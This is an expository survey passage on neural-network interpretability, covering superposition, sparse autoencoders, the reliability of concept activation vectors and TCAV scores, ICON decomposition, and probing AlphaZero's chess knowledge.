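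Elhage and colleagues' two influences on where concepts end up, the activation function and the shortage of filters, work against each other.

A ReLU favours the filter axes partly because it can reliably remove weak false signals only when a filter responds to only one concept. Suppose a filter detects only wheels but gives a false response of 0.2 to some pictures without them, and training has set its constant to −0.3. The sum is then −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the filter detects water as well, a picture with water, which contributes 1, and no wheels can give 1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, instead of the 0.7 it would give without the false wheel signal. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the false signal passes to the next layer.

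The shortage of filters works in the other direction, because a layer can store extra features only by giving them overlapping directions (superposition). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, illustrate it with the smallest possible case, two features that share one number:

h = f₁ − f₂

Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. A later layer can recover the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both results are correct when only the first feature is present (h = 1) or only the second is (h = −1). The scheme fails only when both are present, because then h is 0 and both appear to be absent.

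If each feature is present in a fraction p of the images, independently of the other, both appear together in a fraction p². With p = 5%, that is one image in 400. The average squared error from sharing a filter, summed over both features, is 2p² = 0.005. Storing one feature perfectly and always treating the other as absent gives an error of p = 0.05, ten times as large. Digital clocks and cauliflowers are both rare and seldom appear together, so sharing a filter between them would add very little error.

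This example also shows that a probe can underestimate what a layer contains. A linear regression on h can explain at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU explains about 95% of it at p = 5%. This limit applies to probes that predict a quantity. A linear classifier that labels a feature as present when h is above 0.5 would do as well as the ReLU, because its threshold is also nonlinear.

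In a larger layer, such as one with 256 filters, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of only about 0.06, so the layer can hold many more than 256 directions that barely interfere with each other. The small overlaps add up when many concepts are present at once, so superposition works best when most concepts are absent from most images, as most everyday objects are.

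### Why a polysemantic filter doesn't prove superposition

It is tempting to treat every filter like number 1660 as evidence of superposition, but a plain rotation can produce the same pattern. Suppose a layer without an activation function has two filters and two concepts to store:

A = clock + cauliflower
B = clock − cauliflower

Both filters respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic. But the concepts' directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, and there are no more concepts than filters. Adding A and B cancels the cauliflower, and subtracting B from A cancels the clock, so a later layer can recover either concept without interference. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between the concepts' directions, which a rotation doesn't change, rather than by what single filters respond to. They also require that some decoder can recover the concepts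 from the layer.

A filter can also be polysemantic by accident. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that single units may respond to several concepts even in an untrained network with random weights. Some filters that seem to have several meanings may have a single meaning that is missing from the list of concepts, like the Net2Vec filter for the torsos of grazing animals.

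If the layer is only rotated, a researcher could replace its 256 confusing filters with 256 well-chosen directions and give every concept its own axis. With superposition, no set of 256 directions is enough. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher has to show that the layer holds more recoverable concepts than filters, which requires finding the concepts' directions first.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for better directions

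A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions without labelled examples. It is a small separate network, trained on the activations of one layer. For a list of activations a, it computes

z = ReLU(Wa + b)
â = Dz + c

The list z is much longer than a, often ten times or more. Each entry of z is the strength of one learned feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction in the layer. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to keep the reconstruction â close to a while using as few features as possible. A common way to enforce this is to minimise

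|a − â|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

where λ sets the price of using features. Colin and colleagues used another version, which keeps only the 38 largest entries of z at each position and sets the rest to zero. They gave each SAE ten times as many features as the layer has activations, so the larger networks got 7,680 features each.

An SAE can find directions between the filter axes because its training penalizes the total strength of the features it uses. Suppose a clock in the image raises the activations of two filters by 0.71 each, a step of length 1 along the diagonal. Describing this step with the two filter axes takes two features with a total strength of 1.42, while a single feature along the diagonal needs a strength of only 1. If most images contain at most one of the layer's concepts, the penalty is lowest when each concept has a feature along its own direction.

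An SAE can find clear features in a layer whether the layer is rotated or in superposition, so finding them doesn't show which is the case. The number of SAE features also doesn't measure how many concepts the layer represents. The researcher chooses that number in advance, and Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can split one of the network's features into several SAE features.

Clear-looking features are also weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* similarly reports that automated scores for SAE features didn't separate trained networks from random ones. Both results come from outside convolutional networks, but anyone who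 uses such scores to judge SAEs on images needs the same controls. Researchers have since applied SAEs to game-playing networks too, including an agent that plays Sokoban.

### Splitting a polysemantic filter

An SAE only approximates the layer it describes. Hesse and colleagues instead divide a polysemantic filter into parts inside the original network. They first find filters that contribute substantially to the scores of at least two classes. Such a filter isn't necessarily polysemantic, since a fur filter may help with many breeds of dog. They therefore compare which channels in the previous layer drive the filter for each class, and count the filter as polysemantic if the two patterns have a cosine similarity below 0.5. For filter 1660, the similarity between the clock and cauliflower patterns was 0.47, just under the threshold.

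They then replace the filter with three copies:

1. The first copy loses its connections to the channels that matter mainly for cauliflowers.
2. The second copy loses its connections to the channels that matter mainly for clocks.
3. The third copy loses both sets of connections, so it keeps only what the first two have in common.

Adding the first two copies and subtracting the third gives back the original filter, because the subtraction removes the shared part that would otherwise count twice. The network's output therefore doesn't change.

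Hesse and colleagues did this for every filter in that layer that met their definition. On new images of the first class, the first copy's activation averaged 114% of the original filter's, and the second copy's averaged −9%. On images of the second class, the first copy averaged −21% and the second 125%. The filters combined signals for the two classes that came from largely separate sources in the previous layer.

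The experiment shows that some filters combine signals that the network had kept separate until then, which is hard to reconcile with the view that each filter is a natural unit. Hesse and colleagues name superposition and a rotation as possible causes of the mixing, but the experiment doesn't show which one caused it. The method also uses the network's classes as stand-ins for concepts, and they expect it to work better in later layers, where filters relate more closely to whole objects.

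### Comparing filters with other directions

Several studies have tested whether combinations of filters are easier to understand than single filters. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares single units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet with the principal components of the network's activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Explanations based on the principal components were easier to understand and accounted for more of what the network does.

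This result is compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding, also in AlexNet, that the filter axes are special. They compared filters with random directions, while principal components are fitted to the network's activations. Principal components are also at right angles to one another and never outnumber the filters, so their advantage comes from the choice of axes and doesn't depend on superposition.

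*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports a similar advantage in convolutional networks, where weighted combinations of units captured coherent features better on average than single units did. The evidence comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), which scored units with an automatic index. The researchers checked the index against people's performance on a standard test, in which a person sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images also activates it strongly.

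Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could apparently rule out one of the two new images because it resembled the weakly activating examples, without understanding the unit.

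The flaw affects comparisons between networks most. The ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%, so the ResNet-50 seemed easier to understand. Relative to their own baselines, the ResNet-50 scores 23 points and the transformer about 26, which reverses the order. Comparisons of different directions within one network are probably safer, though the baseline might also differ between filters and combinations.

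Relying on single units can also hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, where they asked people to judge both single units and directions learned by methods such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

For this reason, the later comparison of six vision transformers used only SAE features. The network trained on labelled images had an advantage over DINOv2 and also over three other general-purpose networks of similar size. In networks with easier features, each feature tended to respond to a small, well-defined part of the image. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest score in the clicking task.

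Example images can also mislead when researchers select them by an activation threshold. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that many of the selected images tend to have activations only just above the threshold. A small change in the threshold can then replace many of the images and make a filter or an SAE feature appear to mean something else.

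### What each side would have to concede

Neither single filters nor combinations account for all the evidence. A network's overall accuracy hardly depends on any one filter, some filters mix unrelated concepts, and fitted directions can be easier to understand than single filters, even in AlexNet. But the filter axes are not arbitrary, and removing one filter can badly damage the recognition of particular classes. Polysemantic filters also don't prove superposition.

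The remaining disagreement is about which description better predicts the effects of changing the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) proposes a test. Researchers first remove a filter that responds to curves and measure how much accuracy falls on images of round objects. They then do the same with a weighted combination of filters that responds to curves, removing it by setting the activations along that direction to zero. If accuracy falls more the second time, the network relies more on the combination than on the single filter.

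This comparison could unfairly favor combinations. As in Net2Vec's comparison, a combination can always match a single filter by giving every other filter zero weight, so a researcher free to choose the weights should nearly always find a combination whose removal does at least as much damage. Removing a combination might also do more damage simply because it changes the activations more. A fairer test would choose both the filter and the combination on one set of images, measure the damage on another set, and compare it with the damage from random changes of the same size.

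## How far a concept direction can be trusted

Comparing a filter with a combination of filters is useful only if the combination represents the concept it is named after. A concept activation vector (CAV) gets its name from the person who chose the example pictures. Its direction may change from run to run, or it may be stable and still represent something other than the named concept.

### More random pictures steady the direction but not always the score

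Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how much a CAV varies with the choice of random comparison pictures. They kept the concept pictures fixed and repeatedly trained the CAV with N newly drawn random ones. The sum of the variances of the CAV's weights falls roughly as 1/N, so ten times as many random pictures cut it to about a tenth. They proved this for several ways of computing a CAV, under mild assumptions, and found the same pattern in experiments with up to 300 random pictures per CAV.

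A picture's sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's weights, so its variance also falls as 1/N. But the TCAV score often stops improving, because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose that with 100 random pictures, the error in a picture's sensitivity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how often the sensitivity comes out positive for a picture with a true value of 0 and for one with a true value of 0.05.

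| Random pictures per CAV | Standard deviation of the error | Positive if the true value is 0 | Positive if the true value is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 50% | 69% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 50% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50% | almost 100% |

Using more random pictures settles the sign for the second picture but never for the first. Because all the pictures of a class share one CAV, borderline pictures can change sign together. If 20% of the class's pictures do so, the score changes by 0.2 between runs, however large N is.

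Wenkmann and Garreau recommend subtracting averages and using as many random pictures as possible in one run to get a stable direction, for example to steer a network. For a stable TCAV score, they instead recommend dividing the pictures among many runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues dispute the second recommendation. Splitting a fixed supply of pictures among several CAVs makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. In the table, the picture with a true sensitivity of 0.05 counts as positive in 84% of runs with 400 random pictures but in only 69% of runs with 100. Averaging removes the scatter but not this pull, so two studies of the same network could get different scores just by using different values of N. Schnoor and colleagues would train one CAV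 on all the pictures and replace the yes-or-no votes with their smooth curve. If the errors are bell-shaped, one setting of the curve's steepness gives the same average as the multi-run score, with no more variance. Another setting turns each vote into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

Both remedies deal only with random variation. If the concept pictures or the population of random pictures is unsuitable, a larger N only gives a more stable estimate of the wrong direction.

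### The comparison pictures are half of the definition

*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected value of a difference-of-means CAV is the average activation for the concept minus the average for the comparison population. Changing the comparison population therefore matters as much as changing the concept. Suppose the concept pictures have average activations of (3, 2) on two filters. If the comparison pictures average (1, 2), the CAV is (2, 0). If they average (3, 0) instead, the CAV is (0, 2), which is at right angles to the first even though the concept pictures are the same.

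The 2025 paper also demonstrates a worst case, in a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. The researchers chose a sign for each of three classes, then searched for a CAV that would push each class's sensitivities towards the opposite sign. Different choices of sign produced clearly different sensitivities in the same network. Because the search works directly on activations, it shows how far a bad direction can distort the scores, but not that someone could find ordinary pictures with the same effect.

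A comparison set can also mislead by accident. Nicolson and colleagues made CAVs for signs in skin lesions to examine a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer. The CAVs were more accurate when the comparison pictures were marked as lacking the sign, but CAVs with opposite meanings were then often the most similar to each other. The CAV for regular blood-vessel patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular patterns, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This didn't happen with random comparison pictures. The two CAVs were probably similar because both pointed away from the same pictures.

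A plausible result is weak evidence that a CAV represents its concept. Nicolson and colleagues decided that they couldn't interpret the TCAV scores from either version, even though many had looked convincing. Those scores agreed across layers, and irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect.

### Changing the concept pictures

Small changes to the concept pictures can also make a concept direction misleading. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) changed each colour value in the pictures by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, choosing changes that moved the pictures' activations towards the average for another concept. When they moved pictures of corgis towards honeycombed textures, GoogLeNet appeared to rely on corgis to recognise honeycombs. They could also hide a real connection by moving the pictures towards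 unrelated ones. Pictures of stripes altered using GoogLeNet made stripes seem unimportant for recognising zebras in two other networks as well, one of them a transformer.

Repeating the test with 70 different sets of random pictures didn't prevent this. *GCAV* (2025) repeats the attack and reports that it raised the TCAV score for "dotted" from 0.52 to 0.96 at one layer. As a defence, the paper proposes merging a concept's CAVs from several layers into one. With the merged CAV, the attack still raised the average score over all layers by 43%, compared with 62% for ordinary TCAV.

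Changing the source of the pictures used to train a CAV can change its direction, even when no one has tampered with them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a ResNet-18 scene classifier and trained CAVs for the same 32 concepts on ADE20K and on Pascal, two of the collections that make up Broden. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well. A picture with the concept outscored one without it 92% of the time in ADE20K and 88% of the time in Pascal, where chance is 50%. But the two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

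The researchers suspect that the collections differ too much in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those in ADE20K. Low similarity is a good reason not to call either CAV the network's direction for "rock", though it doesn't prove that the two would give different TCAV scores.

The label a single filter gets also depends on the picture collection used. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection on 123 filters, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal, and 60 of them got very different labels. One filter was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal. The researchers recommend using pictures that resemble the network's training data.

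Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. In one case, the explanation for "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". It would be odd for a network to recognise bathrooms by first recognising objects that are harder to learn. They therefore advise using only concepts that are easy to learn, though they add that this isn't enough to make an explanation correct.

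### Why a good boundary can point the wrong way

Even with unlimited pictures from the right source, a linear classifier's weights usually differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. In the example of horses and grass, they differed because the classifier had to cancel out the effect of grass.

Classifiers also give less weight to noisy filters, including ones that the concept changes a lot. Suppose a concept raises filter A by 2 and filter B by 1, on average. Among pictures with the concept, and equally among those without it, A has a variance of 8 and B a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, then divides each difference by the variance:

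w = (2/8, 1/1) = (0.25, 1)

The classifier relies mainly on filter B, even though the concept mainly changes filter A. The two directions are about 49 degrees apart, and using more pictures wouldn't reduce that angle.

If the classifier's direction differs from the change that adding the concept causes, the TCAV result can be reversed. Suppose the class output rises by 1 for each unit of A and falls by 1 for each unit of B, so the gradient is (1, −1). Adding the concept raises A by 2 and B by 1, which changes the output by 2 − 1 = 1. The classifier's direction, before rescaling, is (0.25, 1), so the sensitivity along it is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. If the gradient is the same for every picture, the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1.

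Multiplying each weight by its filter's variance undoes the distortion, since (8 × 0.25, 1 × 1) = (2, 1). *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the general rule, which also covers filters that vary together:

pattern = Σw

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For linear discriminant analysis, this gives the same direction as subtracting the averages, so a researcher can skip the classifier.

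Pahde and colleagues demonstrated the effect on TCAV with a toy network that computes A − B. Their concept raised A and B equally, so it did not change the output. When they rotated the direction of the unrelated variation, the sensitivity along the classifier's weights changed with the angle, while the sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at zero.

The classifier's direction is also poorly determined when there are few training pictures. In small two- and three-dimensional tests, *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) found that a classifier's direction could rotate considerably while its loss stayed low. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained each of their ResNet-50 probes on 100 pictures, and the probes for all 148 concepts classified every training picture correctly. When a probe has far more weights than training pictures, many directions can classify all the pictures correctly,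 and the one it learns depends on the training algorithm.

The difference of means has done better than an SVM in some tests of changing a network's behaviour. Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into some melanoma pictures, so that networks learned to use them as a shortcut. They then continued training with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that a heatmap method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 55% with an SVM. In ResNet-18, accuracy on pictures with timestamps rose from 54% to 73% with the difference of means and to 59% with the SVM. However, the difference of means also reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%, a larger loss than with the SVM.

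*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a method with one setting that shifts the concept direction gradually from the classifier's weights to the difference of means. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the difference of means.

### Concepts that occur together

Subtracting averages doesn't help if the example pictures of the concept also tend to contain something else. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with three networks, each trained on a different set of artificial pictures of coloured shapes. In the first set, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangles always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar in the first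 network, somewhat similar in the second, and almost the same in the third.

In the second network, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the colour is irrelevant to that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use red. That seems right if "use" means "require", but red could still have raised the output a little, because every red object in the training set was a triangle.

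CAVs can also reflect the absence of other concepts. The CAV for red often had negative similarity with those for blue and green, so it partly measured "not blue" and "not green".

Photographs have many such associations. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared each ordinary CAV with the one from their second probe, trained without any real example of the concept. The average cosine similarity was 0.62. The CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44. Much of an ordinary CAV therefore seems to represent things that merely accompany its concept. Training on object masks helped, as did using probes that ignore where the concept is in the picture.

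*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes adjusting the CAVs of correlated concepts after training to bring them closer to right angles. This reduces the overlap, but some overlap reflects a real similarity between the concepts. For example, CAVs at right angles for brown hair and black hair would hide that both are hair.

### Dividing the credit between correlated concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, examine all the concepts together. They ask how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains once the others have had their share. Every input needs a label for every concept and for the outcome that the network predicts. The method then works as follows:

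1. Find a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the labels that vary together as strongly as possible. The technique for this is called partial least squares.
2. Subtract what these two sums explain and look for another pair, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1%.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Credit them in that order, each with only the variation that higher-ranked concepts haven't explained.
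4. Add up each concept's credit over all the pairs, and report the rest of the variation as unexplained.

For example, suppose an activation depends entirely on a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. A probe for income would explain 0.6² = 36% of the activation's variation, so income would look important. ICON accounts for sex first, which explains 100% of the variation, so it attributes none to income.

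The ranking is a convention, however, and it can be unfair. Suppose an activation equals c₁ + 0.9c₂, where each concept has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.6. The two concepts contribute almost equally, but ICON gives 82% of the credit to the first and 18% to the second. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine which concept deserves the shared part. They chose this rule because it reduces false alarms.

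To test ICON, Rane and colleagues created artificial brain images with 100 labelled concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the network's activations. They scored each method's error from 0 (perfect) to 1. In the last two layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 against 0.15.

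They also tested VGG16 networks that classify skin lesions. One was trained only on pictures without the dark rim of a microscope lens. They then added the rim to the test pictures, gradually raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. At every correlation, ICON gave the rim less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%. In networks that had learned to use the rim as a shortcut, ICON's figure at the output rose to as much as 43%.

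In a similar test, the rim was a real shortcut and a timestamp only appeared alongside it. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. Ordinary CAVs gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the test set. Difference-of-means CAVs were steadier, at about 9%, but still couldn't separate the timestamp from the shortcut.

The researchers also tested one of ICON's findings. They trained a network to identify binge drinkers from brain scans, and it was right 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. A probe also ranked sex highly, but it identified several health measures and binge drinking itself as well. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, as one would expect if the network had relied mainly on sex.

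In a second network, which estimates a person's age from a scan, ICON attributed 77% of the variation in the output to age and left 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status and sex just after age, but further tests gave no evidence that the network used either.

ICON assumes, like an ordinary CAV, that activations encode concepts linearly. Some of the unexplained variation could therefore come from concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly, and some from concepts missing from the list. ICON also relies only on observations of the network, so Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with targeted tests. It is much less convenient than TCAV, because it needs a few hundred inputs, all labelled for every concept, while a TCAV user can test for stripes with 30 pictures from a search engine.

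### Different answers from different layers and positions

Researchers often compute a CAV at just one layer and treat the result as true of the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether CAVs for the same concept at two layers are equivalent. If they are, then for every input, adding the earlier layer's CAV at that layer should have the same effect as adding the later layer's CAV at the later layer.

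Adding a concept activation vector (CAV) at one layer usually can't be matched exactly by adding one fixed vector at a later layer, because the activation function between them is nonlinear. Suppose the later activation is ReLU(a − 1), where a is an activation at the earlier layer. Raising a from 0 to 1 doesn't change the later activation, but raising a from 2 to 3 increases it by 1, so no single step at the later layer can match both. Nicolson and colleagues proved that exact agreement is possible only if the function between the layers is linear, plus a part that repeats exactly with each step along the CAV. In a ResNet-50, they couldn't find an equivalent vector for "striped" even by searching for one directly, although the ordinary CAVs matched better than random directions.

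TCAV scores can also differ between layers. In the same ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive influence on the tiger and leopard classes in a late layer, but the scores from earlier layers suggested no influence. The CAVs for "striped" were over 96% accurate at every layer tested, so their accuracy was no reason to prefer one layer's score over another's.

To see how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score:

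consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a score above chance − 0.5)|

The score is 1 if the influence has the same sign in every layer and 0 if it is positive in half the layers and negative in the other half. A 3–1 split gives 0.5. The average was 0.87 for the ResNet-50, over 6 classes and 16 concepts, and 0.84 for networks trained on the artificial shapes. The score was 0.5 or lower in 14% of cases for the ResNet-50 and 23% for the other networks, which means that the sign in at least a quarter of the layers differed from the sign in the rest.

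Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. *GCAV* instead merges the CAVs from different layers to give a single result. The merging step is designed to reduce differences between layers, so agreement between the merged scores is not independent evidence that the layers agree.

The answer can also depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures, as the CAVs for stripes on the left and right showed. In the melanoma study, the CAV for "dark borders" had its largest weights along the top of the picture in early layers. Nicolson and colleagues retrained it on randomly flipped example pictures, which made it more accurate but hardly evened out its weights. Flipping also didn't resolve the contradiction for "ruler", which had a positive influence on the melanoma output at one layer and a negative influence at another, even though the two CAVs differed by less than 1%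 in accuracy.

### Which checks are worth making

These failures have different causes, so no single test catches them all. Before relying on a CAV, a researcher could reasonably do the following:

- Retrain it with concept pictures from a second source and with a different comparison set. Repeated runs with new random pictures test neither.
- Make likely companions of the concept, such as grass for horses, equally common in both sets of pictures. The difference of means then cancels them.
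- Train a second probe on the first one's false positives. If it is almost as accurate, accuracy is little evidence that the CAV represents the concept.
- Compute the TCAV score with both the classifier's weights and the difference of means. If the sign changes, unrelated variation is probably affecting one of them.
- Report the results for every layer tested, along with the number of runs and of random pictures per run.
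- Plot the size of the weights at each position, unless position is part of the concept.

Nicolson and colleagues argue that the problems they found are not a reason to abandon CAVs, and some of their results support this. When colour, shape and texture were independent, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles", as they should. In the ResNet-50, layers disagreed completely in only about 2% of cases.

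*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), a paper on analysing brain activity, suggests the more cautious approach of interpreting only a classifier's accuracy and ignoring its weights. This avoids the problem with the boundary, but it also rules out TCAV, which needs a direction, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the concept.

Researchers who can edit the inputs can measure a concept's effect on the output directly, which is better than relying on a CAV. They can make pairs of pictures with and without the concept, as Pahde and colleagues did with timestamps, then run them through the whole network and compare the outputs.

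## What changes when the probed network is an agent

An agent's actions help determine what it observes next, whereas an image classifier has no effect on the photographs it is given. The agent's observations also come in long runs that are nearly identical. Many of the concepts that matter to an agent concern a particular square or the future, and each output is only one step in a longer course of action. These differences affect how researchers should design a probing experiment.

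Most of the evidence comes from board games, and little of it concerns small convolutional policies like the maze network. The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Its convolutional network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A separate tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) probed the network without the search, at every depth and at many points in training. The network is large, with 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 16,384 activations.

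### Inputs that depend on the agent's own play

A strong chess player seldom leaves the queen open to capture, so positions with a capturable queen become rarer in an agent's own games as it improves. If researchers probed each stage of training on games from that stage, a change in the probe's accuracy could come from the network or from the positions. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by probing every stage on the same positions, taken from 100,000 human games.

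AlphaZero did not train on human games, as Lovering, Forde and colleagues point out in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of an agent that plays the board game Hex. They generated their boards with a program instead. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained agents on miniature boards, for which no database of games exists. They took positions from games between many saved versions of their agents and added noise to the choice of moves, so that no single version's style of play would dominate.

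An agent's habits can also make concepts correlate. If an agent always castles before attacking, "has castled" and "is attacking" will occur together in its games, and a probe for one may detect the other, much as a probe for horses can detect grass. Adding positions from other players or from partly random play weakens the correlation.

### Keeping whole episodes together

Neighbouring positions in a chess game differ by one move. AlphaZero's input also includes the seven preceding positions, so neighbouring inputs overlap heavily. If researchers shuffle all the positions before splitting them into training and test sets, many test positions will have a near-copy in the training set. A probe can then do well by recognising the game instead of the concept. Researchers can avoid this by putting each whole episode, such as one game or one run through a level, in either the training set or the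 test set. Episodes that use the same level should all go in the same set.

Correlated frames also make results look more certain than they are. Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames from 20 episodes, the concept stays the same throughout each episode, and a probe is right 80% of the time. If the frames were independent, the standard error of that accuracy would be √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. If the probe gets whole episodes right or wrong, there are only 20 independent results, and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or 8.9 points.

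McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions but then sampled individual positions, so the same game could contribute to both the training and test sets. This probably did little harm to the results for concepts with continuous values. They drew about 100,000 training positions from 100,000 games, so a test position typically had only about one training position from its own game, usually many moves away. The overlap would be a much bigger problem in a study that keeps every frame from a few hundred episodes.

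### What a probe can read without any training

A weighted sum of a photograph's pixels can't reliably detect a dog, but many chess concepts are easy to read from AlphaZero's input. The input has a separate 8 × 8 map for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands. Adding up the values in a side's rook map gives its number of rooks. A probe that can count rooks from the tenth block's activations therefore shows nothing about what the network learned.

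McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained their probes on the raw input and on the network before training. Only an improvement over both baselines is evidence of learning. They scored continuous concepts by r² (the share of variation explained) and yes-or-no concepts by 2 × accuracy − 1, which equals the recovery measure from *When Does Reward Teach State?* when the examples are balanced. As a further control, they trained probes to predict random labels, and these scored zero throughout.

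The raw-input baseline can still be too low. These probes are trained with a penalty on the sum of their absolute weights, which limits how many activations they can use. In a longer preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that probes could count either side's pieces from the raw input, but could predict the difference between the sides only after the network was trained. The difference is an exact weighted sum of the inputs, so it was linearly available from the start, but the penalty kept the probe from using enough inputs to compute it. The probe's later success shows that training made the information more compact.

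### One probe per square or one for the whole board

In every block, AlphaZero's grid is the same size as the board, so each grid position corresponds to a square. McGrath and colleagues nevertheless trained one probe on the whole grid, with a separate weight for every filter at every square. In the preprint, they explain how such a probe can miss a concept that the network represents perfectly. Suppose one filter's output is positive on the square of any enemy queen that can be captured and zero elsewhere. The penalty may leave the probe with weights only for the squares where such queens most often stand. If those squares account for 60% of the cases, the probe misses the other 40%, even though the filter marks them all.

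A probe that uses the same 256 weights at every square would not have this problem. It predicts a label for each square, such as "the queen here can be captured", and gets 64 labelled examples from each position, though they are not independent. But it can't combine information from different squares, so it is a poor choice for a concept such as which side is winning. Per-square probes suit Sokoban, where many concepts concern a single square.

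The layout of the board also affects how accuracy changes with depth. A bishop in one corner can attack a queen in the opposite corner, seven squares away. Each 3 × 3 convolution passes information only one square further, so the activations at the queen's square can't reflect the attack until the seventh convolution. Accuracy can therefore rise over the early blocks just because each square's activations depend on more of the board.

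### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation of a position combines hand-written scores for things like material and king safety. They added 116 of their own, including pins and forks. In the fully trained network, the probes found several patterns:

| Concept | Probe accuracy by depth |
|---|---|
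| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks |
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and imbalance | peaks in an early block, then drops sharply |
| Number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | low everywhere |

For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 of a million and then rose quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. When accuracy drops in later blocks, the network may have used the information and discarded it, or encoded it in a way that a linear probe can't read. Either way, someone who probed only the last block would wrongly conclude that the network never computes the concept.

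McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's scoring formula can leave out such captures because its search resolves the exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it would help for its network's evaluation to account for the capture in advance.

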